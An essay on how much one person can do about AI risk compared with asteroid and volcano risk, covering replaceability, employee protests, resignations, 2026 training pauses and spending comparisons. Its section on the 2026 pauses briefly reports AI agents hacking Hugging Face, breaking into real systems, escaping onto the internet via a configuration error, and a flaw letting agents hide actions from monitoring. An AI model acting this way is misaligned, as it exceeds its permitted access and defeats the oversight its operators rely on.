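Outside the United States, the value of a citizen's political effort depends on how much influence her government has over frontier AI per citizen. New Zealand has about 5.3 million people and the United States about 340 million, or 64 times as many. If a citizen's influence on her government is inversely proportional to population, a New Zealander's effort does at least as much good as an American's if New Zealand's government has at least 1/64 of the American government's influence over frontier AI. It probably has less. The Netherlands has 18 million people, so its threshold is about 1/19, which it could easily meet because it controls exports of ASML's chip-making machines.

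EU citizens can influence rules that apply to any company selling in the EU, including American ones. In Britain, a member of parliament (MP) represents about 100,000 people, far fewer than a member of the US House. But British parties usually tell their MPs how to vote, so a constituent may achieve more by writing to ask an MP to raise the issue with a minister or within the party than by trying to change the MP's vote.

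US law bars foreign citizens who are not permanent residents from donating to candidates or super PACs, though they may support research and educational charities. People in China have influence over a government that matters a great deal, but campaigning there can be dangerous, and the American experiments offer little guidance. Officials and researchers whom the government already trusts are better placed to raise the issue.

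## How to judge influence from inside AI companies

A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a model the week before its launch can report it directly to the people who decide whether to launch, while a voter with the same worry has to wait for an election, a law and a regulator. But an employee who sells subscriptions may have little more say over a launch than a customer does.

An employee can estimate her influence by asking what she decides or could withhold, whether colleagues would act with her, and who would replace her. A tester chooses which dangers to look for, and a senior manager may be able to refuse to approve a launch. Either can also resign, which hurts the company most if she knows things a replacement couldn't learn quickly. If the company can replace the manager within a week with someone who will approve the launch, her refusal delays it by only a week.

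### Replaceability

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the same thing if a given person had not. When 80,000 Hours started, it made this one of its key ideas, using the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Many of the patients would have lived anyway, because the hospital would have hired another surgeon.

Suppose Ana is the best applicant for a job testing models at a frontier company, and Ben is the next best. Their work can be measured by the number of serious flaws each would find and get fixed in a year:

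- Ana in the job: 10
- Ben in the job: 7
- Ben at a non-profit that has no other suitable candidate: 4

If Ana takes the job, she fixes 10 flaws and Ben fixes 4 doing something else, for a total of 14. If she stays out of the field, Ben takes the job and fixes 7. Her effect is therefore 7 flaws, which is the difference between her and Ben in the job (10 − 7) plus the 4 that Ben fixes when she takes it.

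Ana's effect can change a lot depending on what Ben does instead. Suppose the non-profit could have hired Chloe, who would fix 3 flaws there but leave the field if she weren't hired. Ben's move then adds only 1 fix, and Ana's effect falls to 4. If Ben would instead take a job that adds 2 serious flaws a year to other models, Ana's effect is 1. If the company would sooner leave the post empty than hire Ben, her effect is the full 10. Ana's own alternatives also matter. If a government institute offers her a job with an effect of 8, calculated the same way, she should take it unless her effect at the company would be greater.

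One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* argues that a research assistant has no counterfactual effect if someone else would have done the job equally well. That is true only if the other candidate would do nothing useful elsewhere. If Ana were as good as Ben, choosing her would make no difference to the job itself, but the 4 flaws Ben would find at the non-profit would still count.

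80,000 Hours later decided that it had overstated the importance of replaceability. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that employers often can't find a good substitute at the same salary, and that the top candidate may be much better than the next. 80,000 Hours apologised because its earlier advice may have put people off jobs where they would have done a lot of good.

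It also objects to excusing harmful work on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. If Ana is a better engineer than Ben, a dangerous project moves faster with her than with him. AI companies short of skilled staff may hire both, in which case her work adds to his.

### When staff act together

#### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let its contract expire the following year and promised not to build AI for weapons. Staff pressure is the most likely cause, since Google had defended the work until then. However, executives had told staff the contract was worth only about $9 million, so giving it up cost the company little.

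The protest did much less to change what the Pentagon could do, partly because companies can be replaceable too. Other contractors, including Palantir, carried on with Maven, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons.

The same problem came up in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Google and OpenAI were said to be negotiating to take over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees urged the companies to resist the Pentagon's pressure. One company's refusal achieves far more if its rivals also refuse, so a letter signed by staff at several companies makes more sense than separate protests.

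#### The revolt at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

Investors were also pressing for his return, and many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. But the threat of losing nearly all the staff was probably decisive. Far fewer than 700 departures would have crippled OpenAI, so no single signature decided the outcome. The people who wrote the letter and persuaded the first colleagues to sign it each had much more influence than those who signed near the end.

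This probably did not make AI safer. OpenAI had presented its non-profit board as a check on the company's commercial interests, and the revolt showed that the board could not remove the chief executive against the wishes of staff and investors. Employees who raise safety concerns may not get the same support from colleagues, because solidarity and financial interest both favored the revolt in 2023 but would conflict over slowing down.

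#### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counts 1,134 signatures that day, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 by 2 August and lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

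CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) makes the letter sound stronger than it was. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for slowing down if that ever became necessary.

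OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Its statement, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, says AI development may one day become so fast that the world will need to pace it, but it didn't commit OpenAI to anything immediate. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI's executives might have said something similar without the letter.

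One person's contribution is easier to trace. Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing" while she was a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter she later wrote with her colleagues Korbak and Balesni. The letter also says that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition. Altman and Amodei have both adopted Wang's term. Sharing a term may make an agreement between rival chief executives slightly easier, though it doesn't slow AI development by itself.

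### Resignations and whistleblowing

An employee who resigns loses her access but gains more freedom to speak. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff who wanted that freedom could also lose their shares. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down and ended the practice after journalists covered the story. Although Kokotajlo needed that coverage, this is one of the clearest cases of a single employee changing a company's policy, and it left staff who resigned later freer to speak.

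Jacob Coxon reached a far larger audience when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Within a week, Amodei called for slower development and Altman agreed. US senators were discussing a law that would require developers to show they were taking reasonable precautions. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the proposal is unlikely to become law.

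Coxon can't take all the credit for this, because Amodei had signed the July letter and the summer's hacks had already alarmed people. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, note that the chief executives' statements also drew more attention to the danger.

Other resignations suggest that timing mattered. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers had publicly left both companies in February, without a comparable response. By September there had been serious incidents, and important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Most people who resign will get much less attention than Coxon did, and they can't regain their access if nobody listens.

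#### Speaking out while employed

Staff who stay can share what they know with outside experts, but may not know how much the company allows. In October 2026 OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

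The researchers say they acted within the rules at the time. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI hasn't said exactly what they did wrong, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the danger of letting companies regulate themselves. He works with AI whistleblowers, so he is hardly neutral, but part of his argument doesn't depend on who is right. If colleagues can't tell why the three researchers were fired, they may stop sharing even the concerns that the rules allow.

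The law offers such employees little help. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worries AI safety staff is legal. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees California's law protects. A federal bill would cover reports of serious dangers to the public, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). An employee therefore has good reason to see a lawyer before sharing any documents.

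### What caused the pauses of 2026

In July 2026 Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's models also broke into real computer systems, and both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

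Incidents seem to have done more than individuals to bring about these pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic have different staff and leaders, but both paused evaluations after similar break-outs. At OpenAI, warnings without an incident seem to have achieved much less. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that staff had been raising problems with executives and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. The company moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work only in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack.

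That comparison relies on five anonymous sources, and OpenAI says it already kept its most sensitive work in separate systems with tight access controls. The earlier warnings may also have had a delayed effect, because engineers who already know where the weaknesses are can fix them faster once executives give them time.

The shelved release is the best candidate for an example of individual influence. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*, a repost of a newspaper report, says OpenAI scrapped the release after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. Without their tests, the company might have released the model. But The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, which would also have annoyed customers. OpenAI launched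 GPT-6.1 Sol the same week, so it still had a new model to sell. This would be stronger evidence of the researchers' influence if OpenAI had held back a model that worked well.

People also shaped what OpenAI did after the incidents. It let METR staff and a Redwood Research contractor, both from AI safety organisations, work in its offices for six days, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The attack did not force OpenAI to do this. In a separate review, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

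The 11-day pause was useful mainly because OpenAI used the time to repair its defences, after its own test agents had found ways to escape onto the internet. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. At the end of that month, when the pause had been over for four weeks, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the pause in place until independent oversight exists, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

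### Whether to join a frontier company to make it safer

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024) answers "it's complicated". The case for joining is that safety staff at these companies have access to stronger models, more computing power and better information than outside researchers, and that some of these jobs are very hard to fill. A careful company can also set an example. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that ties its safeguards to how dangerous its models become, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar policies within about a year.

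The case against joining these companies is that most of their jobs speed up AI development, which leaves less time to make it safe. 80,000 Hours thinks that safety jobs are often worth taking even though they can speed up AI too. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that no company has a workable plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change this. If a company did find an important safety method, its contracts might also stop the researcher from taking the idea elsewhere.

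In reply to concerns about speed, supporters of joining AI companies argue that a slowdown now could make later progress more sudden, because chips would keep accumulating in the meantime. They also argue that a responsible company at the front may keep careless ones from leading. This second argument works only if the company is more responsible than its rivals, and employees of every company have a motive to believe this about their own.

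Employees can also lose some of their independence. Pay is high and often structured to reward staying, so people may remain longer than they think they should. Their views may drift towards their colleagues' for social reasons rather than because of good arguments. If an employee keeps shares in the company, a regulator or an independent evaluator may not trust her later.

David Robinson's career at OpenAI offers evidence both for and against individual influence. Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* reports that he helped draft the company's main safety policy and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In October 2026 he resigned, writing that OpenAI was sprinting from launch to launch without enough care. The company replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Robinson evidently influenced what OpenAI wrote down and measured, but by his own account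 he couldn't change how fast it worked.

80,000 Hours has also become more cautious about jobs at AI companies. An older version of its review, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, listed the chance to shape a company's approach to safety as a benefit. The later version says wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. Koehler (2024), introducing the update to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, says events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about such jobs.

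The case for joining is therefore strongest for someone whose job would give her control over security, testing or launches. It is weak for an engineer who would work on making models more capable and hope to persuade colleagues in informal conversations. Anyone who joins can protect some of her independence by writing down beforehand what would make her leave, and by saving enough money to quit.

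Outside evaluators can now get some of the access that employees have without joining the company. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations to assess its models from inside. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people from Apollo will work there for four months. They can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential details. Zvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The evaluators from Apollo can't stop a launch, but OpenAI can't fire them for what they find, because Apollo employs them.

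### Moving into the field from outside

People who want to work on AI risk full time can also go to a government institute, a non-profit or a university. Nobody seems to know what share of those who try to switch succeed, because the people who give up are hard to count. If the field of about 1,100 people that McAleese counted grows by 21% a year, it adds roughly 230 jobs a year, and more jobs open up when people leave.

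MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, surveyed its former participants in 2024. More than three-quarters of those who replied were working on AI safety, but only about half replied, and people who had left the field may have been less likely to answer. MATS also turns away most applicants, so its participants were already promising, and their results are a poor guide to a typical career changer's chances.

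A newcomer may add least in the jobs that are easiest to qualify for. A contributor to another forum discussion, *replaceability concerns and possible responses*, points out that many non-research jobs at non-profits require little experience, so hundreds of people want them. The best applicant may be barely better than the second best. A manager who has built large teams, or an engineer who can design ways to monitor chips, has less competition. People in the field also say they lack experienced leaders.

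A small chance of getting a full-time job can be worth as much as a guaranteed evening of work each week. Two hours a week for 50 weeks is 100 hours a year, while a full-time job is about 2,000, so a 5% chance of getting the job offers the same number of hours on average. The chance needs to be higher if someone else would have done some of the work anyway. In the version of the hiring example with Chloe, Ana's effect was 40% of the work she did herself. At that rate, the chance of getting the job would have to be 12.5% to match evening work that nobody else would have done. This calculation leaves out retraining and any cut in pay, but someone needs only a few months of evenings to test her chances by doing a small research project and sending it with her applications.

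Donating is the main alternative for someone who is well paid and unlikely to get such a job. 80,000 Hours argues that donations are much less replaceable than work, because few people give away 30% of their income and the money would probably not otherwise have gone to charity. For AI safety this advantage has shrunk, because the large funders' budgets are growing faster than the number of people they can pay.

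## What individuals have done about asteroids and volcanoes

One person can't deflect an asteroid or stop an eruption any more than she can stop a company from training an AI model. Powerlessness over AI is therefore a reason to choose asteroids or volcanoes only if one person has more influence over them. Asteroid defence is the most useful comparison because a few people started it from almost nothing and NASA now spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on it.

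### How asteroid defence began

For decades, the idea that an asteroid could cause a disaster led to no practical action. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) mentions a Harvard astronomer who wrote about the danger in 1941, and an MIT engineering class that worked out in the late 1960s how to stop an asteroid on course for the Earth. Chapman, an astronomer, took part in much of what followed, so he knows the story first-hand but may overrate the people he worked with.

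In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues reported that a thin layer of rock in Italy was rich in iridium, a metal that is rare on the Earth's surface but more common in asteroids. They argued that an asteroid impact had killed off the dinosaurs. That June, a group of NASA's outside advisers proposed that the agency study the danger from asteroids and comets. Chapman knows of no evidence that the Alvarez discovery prompted the proposal. The coincidence resembles the simultaneous inventions that Barnett and his colleagues cite, and it suggests that if either group had not raised the subject, somebody else soon would have.

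The geologist Eugene Shoemaker was harder to replace. He helped prove that an impact made Meteor Crater in Arizona, and in the 1970s he and Eleanor Helin ran one of the first surveys for near-Earth asteroids. In 1981 he chaired a NASA workshop that compared the danger of impacts with other natural hazards, but he took on too much work and never finished the report. According to Chapman, a NASA committee largely repeated the workshop's analysis in 1992, so Shoemaker's failure to finish the report may have delayed the field by several years.

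Private donors mattered because official budgets were small. As late as 1998, NASA paid only a quarter of the costs of Spacewatch, a survey that the astronomer Tom Gehrels had started in Arizona, and donors paid most of the rest. NASA was then spending $1.4 million to $1.8 million a year on all its searches. A gift of $100,000 would have added about 6% to that, but equals about 0.03% of NASA's planetary defence budget for 2026.

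#### Getting the attention of Congress

In 1989 Chapman and the astronomer David Morrison published a book with a chapter on the danger. Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff, including Terry Dawson, who worked for Representative George Brown. The professional society for aerospace engineers also lobbied Congress. In 1990 Dawson, at Brown's request, drafted an instruction to NASA to study how to find and deflect dangerous asteroids.

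The resulting report on detection, the Spaceguard Survey, edited by Morrison (1992), proposed six new telescopes that would find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km within 25 years. They would cost about $50 million, plus about $10 million a year to run. Dawson and Brown had gotten the study written, but they couldn't persuade NASA to build the telescopes. Morrison later told Congress, in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002), that there had been very little support at the time outside the House committee he was addressing.

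### What luck added

In early 1993 Eugene and Carolyn Shoemaker and David Levy discovered a comet orbiting Jupiter. Volunteers did much of the work in their observing programme, and the Shoemakers reported that NASA gave them no money that year. In July 1994 the comet, Shoemaker-Levy 9, crashed into Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth that people could see through small telescopes in their gardens.

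The Space Review's *US space policy and planetary defense* argues that without this comet, policy on finding asteroids would probably have advanced far more slowly, if at all. That is plausible, but Chapman's chronology shows that the comet wasn't enough. Congress asked NASA for a search plan before the impacts had finished. Shoemaker, again overcommitted, delivered it nearly a year late. By then the public had lost interest, the Democrats had lost the House and Dawson was gone. NASA sent the plan to Congress in August 1995 but recommended against carrying it out because money was short.

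Luck helped again in 1998. In March, astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid had a small chance of hitting Earth in 2028, then withdrew the warning a day later. Two Hollywood films about impacts were due that summer. In May, members of both parties criticised NASA's inattention at House subcommittee hearings, and NASA promised to do more.

In 1998, Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 km wide within ten years, according to *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* by Landis, Johnson and Fast. Astronomers then knew of about 200, roughly 20% of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA reached 90% at the end of 2010, two years late, mainly by refurbishing old telescopes.

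These few people had a great deal of influence over a small risk. If together they brought the survey forward by ten years, the chance of an asteroid wider than 1 km hitting Earth in those ten years was 1 in 50,000, assuming one such impact every 500,000 years. The survey would then have helped only if somebody could have used the warning to deflect the asteroid or prepare for the impact.

### Where the money came from

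In July 2003, *An Open Letter to Congress on Near Earth Objects* (2003) went to the leaders of the committees responsible for NASA's work and budget. At the end of 2005, Congress set the present goal for objects at least 140 metres wide, with a 2020 deadline. SpaceNews reports that Representative Dana Rohrabacher sponsored the original bill. He had chaired the subcommittee that held the 1998 hearings, so he may not have needed the letter to persuade him.

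The law did not fund the search. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000% in 10 years*, reports that NASA spent less than $4 million a year on it for the next five years, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel. Spending then rose to $20.4 million in 2012, $40.5 million in 2014 and $157 million in 2019, although the arguments for the search had not changed.

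Dreier, who works for the Planetary Society, a membership group that promotes space exploration, attributes much of the growth to other interests. The first two big increases came when NASA was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one. Later, when a Maryland laboratory was about to finish building a spacecraft and had no other planetary mission to manage, Congress began funding its next project, the DART deflection test, before NASA had formally asked for it. Dreier infers these motives partly from timing, but NASA's budget requests do mention the astronauts.

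Dreier's account also casts doubt on the effect of another lucky event, the explosion of an asteroid over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013. The Space Review credits the explosion with a temporary increase in funding, but Dreier points out that the White House had already settled its request for the 2014 increase before the explosion.

Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* (2022) presents planetary defence as evidence that elected officials will sometimes pay for distant benefits, since the politicians who funded it will almost certainly be dead before anyone needs it. If Dreier is right, many of them were also paying for jobs and human spaceflight. A campaigner therefore has reason to find out who else would gain from a proposal. The 99 to 1 Senate vote on state AI laws also depended on people with other motives.

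### The campaigns over NASA's budget

In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47% for 2026. The Planetary Society organised a campaign against the cuts. Kiraly, the society's director of government relations, describes it as the largest of its kind. Supporters sent Congress nearly 85,000 messages, and more than 300 people came to two lobbying days. Astronomy's *Advocates rally to “Save NASA Science” amidst government shutdown* (2025) independently reports nearly 300 people at the October event, which the society held with 20 other organisations. *NSS Mobilizes for “The Day of Action to Save NASA Science”* (2025) announced the participation of one of them, the National Space Society, which is also a membership group.

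In January 2026 Congress gave NASA science $7.25 billion, about 1% less than the year before, instead of the $3.9 billion the White House wanted. The House passed the bill by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15.

Kiraly claims too much in saying that the victory happened because tens of thousands of people took action. Many members of Congress have NASA centres or contractors in their states, and Senate appropriators had backed about $7.3 billion for science in July 2025, months before the October event. The lopsided final votes don't measure support for NASA, because the bill also funded several other departments. The best evidence for the campaign's influence is that the final law contained wording its organisers had asked for, which requires NASA to spend at least the allotted sum on each science division. The House bill had included that wording in July, so the campaign may have helped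 to keep it there.

Very little of the money was for asteroid defence. The White House had wanted to keep the NEO Surveyor telescope, and Congress added $33.7 million to the White House's request. Congress also provided $20 million to save OSIRIS-APEX, the mission to the asteroid Apophis, from cancellation. Together these added $53.7 million, compared with $3.3 billion for NASA science as a whole. If the campaign was responsible for 10% of both increases, each message brought in an average of about $3,900 for science, but only $63 for asteroid work. One more message probably added less than the average because Congress already strongly opposed the cuts.

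An earlier campaign is a better test, because that time the telescope was in danger. NASA had planned to spend $170 million on it in 2023, but the White House asked for far less. The two societies wrote jointly to the House Appropriations Committee on 16 June 2022. Twelve days later the committee added $55 million, bringing the total to $94.9 million, according to the National Space Society's *NSS Thanks the House Appropriations Committee for $55M to Defend Our Planet from Asteroids*. The society attributes the increase to the groups' joint work. The letter may have helped, but committee staff usually start writing such bills well before the vote. The total was still little more than half of what NASA had planned.

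Advocates also have to defend NASA's science budget every year. The White House proposed another deep cut to it for 2027, and in April 2026 more than 130 volunteers held 280 meetings with congressional offices in one day (Kiraly, 2026, *Save NASA Science returns to Capitol Hill*).

### Volcanoes

In a 2022 article in *Nature*, Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani tried to do for large eruptions what Morrison and Chapman had done for asteroids. The article came out seven months after an eruption in Tonga that Mani called "the volcanic equivalent of an asteroid just missing the Earth". According to the University of Cambridge, the two researchers wanted a search for the volcanoes behind past eruptions, better monitoring, public education, and research into countering the cooling that large eruptions cause. Only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer near them, and volcanologists had been asking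 for a dedicated satellite for more than twenty years.

The article got wide news coverage and interested other volcanologists, but no organisation existed to coordinate them. Cassidy and Mani therefore founded a charity, the Global Volcano Risk Alliance. In *Introducing: the Global Volcano Risk Alliance charity*, Cassidy (2025) says the charity had raised over £92,000 in money and donated services, and had run a pilot education programme in Indonesia. The United Nations disaster-risk office featured the charity's policy brief in a 2025 report.

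Other institutions have shown some interest. An official from the same UN office joined Mani in presenting *Assessing systemic risk response to globally disruptive volcanic eruptions*. The World Meteorological Organization's *Advancing Early Warnings for Volcanic Hazards* describes a workshop in Geneva where participants called for more volcanologists at the UN and secure funding for preparedness. Nobody has yet turned these recommendations into a programme like NASA's. But the asteroid researchers waited 17 years after Shoemaker's workshop for their first search goal, so slow progress after four years doesn't show that the volcanologists have failed.

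#### What one more donor or specialist could add

The charity's appeal for 2026 shows how small this field is. It asked for £85,400, made up of:

- £35,000 for preparedness in Indonesian schools
- £23,300 for a founder's part-time salary and running costs
- £15,000 for a trip to assess monitoring in Bolivia
- £11,000 for a policy event in Geneva
- £1,100 for scenario exercises and reports

A £1,000 donation would cover more than 1% of the budget, while $1,000 given to AI safety would add less than a millionth to the philanthropy expected in 2026.

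Funding a large share of a small budget is valuable only if the work succeeds. In *Interventions that delay the eruption have the risk of making the future eruption more intense*, a volcanologist credits long-term education with helping to prevent any direct deaths when La Soufrière erupted on St Vincent in 2021. The government had also ordered an evacuation the day before the explosions began, so education deserves only part of the credit. Someone mainly worried about a global famine has more reason to fund the policy work than the school programmes.

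A specialist could make a large difference by finding the sources of past eruptions. Most of the large eruptions in the ice-core record still have no known source, and Cassidy says few people have studied the sediments of lakes and seas in regions such as Southeast Asia. In 2013 a team led by the French geographer Franck Lavigne traced one of the largest sulphur spikes of the past few thousand years to Samalas, a volcano in Indonesia. From each such discovery, governments learn of another volcano that needs watching. But it is hard to get paid for this work, since the charity's budget doesn't cover even one full-time salary.

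### How one person's influence compares

One reason to choose volcanoes over AI safety is that fewer people work on them. Suppose the equivalent of one person works full time on advocacy about very large eruptions. A second would double the effort, while one more person in AI safety would add about 0.1% to the 1,100 McAleese counted. If each doubling solved the same share of either problem, the new volcano advocate would solve a share about 760 times as large as the new AI safety worker would. That overstates the difference, because this logarithmic model is unreliable when almost nobody works on a problem, and volcano observatories also employ people whose work would help. A newcomer to AI safety can also join organisations that already have managers, data and contacts in government.

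Asteroid defence used to be just as small. Morrison once remarked that on a typical night more people worked behind the counter of a local McDonald's than searched the skies for dangerous asteroids (Astronomy, 2004). Today, someone who wants the kind of influence Morrison and Dawson had is more likely to find it in work on volcanoes or AI policy.

#### Opposition

Asteroid surveys have met some resistance, though no super PAC spends money against them. Some planetary scientists saw the surveys as competition for research money, and jokes about the subject made officials wary of it. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to practise deflecting asteroids with nuclear bombs, which alarmed Carl Sagan and others. The arguments now are mostly about who should be in charge. In *NASA or the Space Force*, by the space journalist Leonard David, the defence analyst Peter Garretson wants the US military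 to take over, while the former astronaut Rusty Schweickart says other countries would not trust it.

Organised opposition makes AI harder to influence, because a rival donor can cancel out a donation and a company can lobby against a bill. It also makes more decisions close. One extra message could hardly have changed a vote of 397 to 28, but a few calls could matter to a contested AI bill. A person can also help to stop a bad AI law, while asteroid defence offers few such opportunities. On balance, opposition still makes AI harder to influence than work on asteroids and volcanoes, where a sensible proposal mainly has to overcome indifference.

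#### Measuring success

Asteroid searchers can say what percentage of their targets they have found. This let Congress write a goal into law, and it let the committee's chairman point out at a hearing in May 2025, five years after the deadline, that NASA was still less than halfway there. Landis and colleagues note that amateurs often help to track newly discovered objects, so someone with a free evening and a good enough telescope can contribute a measurement that astronomers will use, whereas someone who writes a letter about AI will probably never find out whether it had any effect.

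Having a measure of progress favours work on asteroids, but the percentage of objects found now refers mostly to those too small to end civilisation. A donor who cares mainly about extinction could help raise that percentage while hardly reducing the risk of extinction. Volcanologists can count instruments, but the count is a poor guide to whether people would have enough to eat after a large eruption. AI has no agreed measure, which makes it easier to waste effort without noticing.

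#### Time

It took 30 years to get from the Alvarez paper to a catalogue of 90% of the largest asteroids. The delay was acceptable because the danger was small and didn't grow. AI campaigners may not have that long, because some leaders in the field expect AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032. Slow methods, such as building a profession or waiting for a sympathetic committee chairman, are therefore less likely to work in time. But the hacks of summer 2026 have already helped campaigners by drawing the kind of attention that a comet drew to asteroid research.

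A short deadline also affects which risk a person should work on first. Over ten years, the chance of an impact by an undiscovered asteroid wider than 1 km is about 1 in a million, while the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption is about 1 in 60, so it is riskier to put off work on volcanoes. Companies and governments may make the most important decisions about AI within those ten years, and she can't influence them afterwards.

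## How to combine the estimates and choose

Multiplying each risk by its tractability and dividing by current spending gives a rough ranking. The next dollar lowers the chance of extinction this century by about:

risk this century × k ÷ annual spending

Here k is tractability, which is 7.2% if each doubling of spending solves another 5% of the problem. The formula divides the risk over a century by the spending in one year, but it does this for every danger, so the comparison is fair.

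### A calculation with round numbers

Take these assumed inputs, which only illustrate the method:

| Danger | Chance of extinction this century | Spending a year | Risk per $1 billion spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1 in 1,000,000 | $300 million | 0.00033% |
| AI | 1 in 100 | $1 billion | 1% |
| Super-eruptions | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | 1% |

If all three risks are equally tractable, an extra dollar spent on AI lowers the chance of extinction 3,000 times as much as a dollar spent on asteroids, and exactly as much as a dollar spent on super-eruptions. If each doubling of spending cuts a risk by 5%, an extra $1 million lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1.4 million when spent on AI or super-eruptions, and by about 1 in 4 billion when spent on asteroids.

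The tie wouldn't last, because another $10 million would double the super-eruption budget and halve the value of the next dollar spent there. Doing the same for AI risk would take another $1 billion.

### The same calculation with sourced inputs

Philanthropists expect to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, and NASA has about $338 million for planetary defence. Nobody has a reliable total for spending on very large eruptions, so the $10 million figure is a guess. The table shows how many times as much extinction risk the next dollar removes if it is spent on AI rather than on asteroids or eruptions.

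| Estimates of the risks | AI against asteroids | AI against super-eruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Round numbers, as above | 3,000 | 1 |
| Ord's figures for all three | 19,000 | 6 |
| Superforecasters' median for AI (0.38%), middle estimates for the others | 710 | 6 |
| Superforecasters' median for AI, high estimates for the others | 86 | 0.2 |
| Lowest estimate for AI (1 in 1,000,000), middle estimates for the others | 0.2 | 0.002 |

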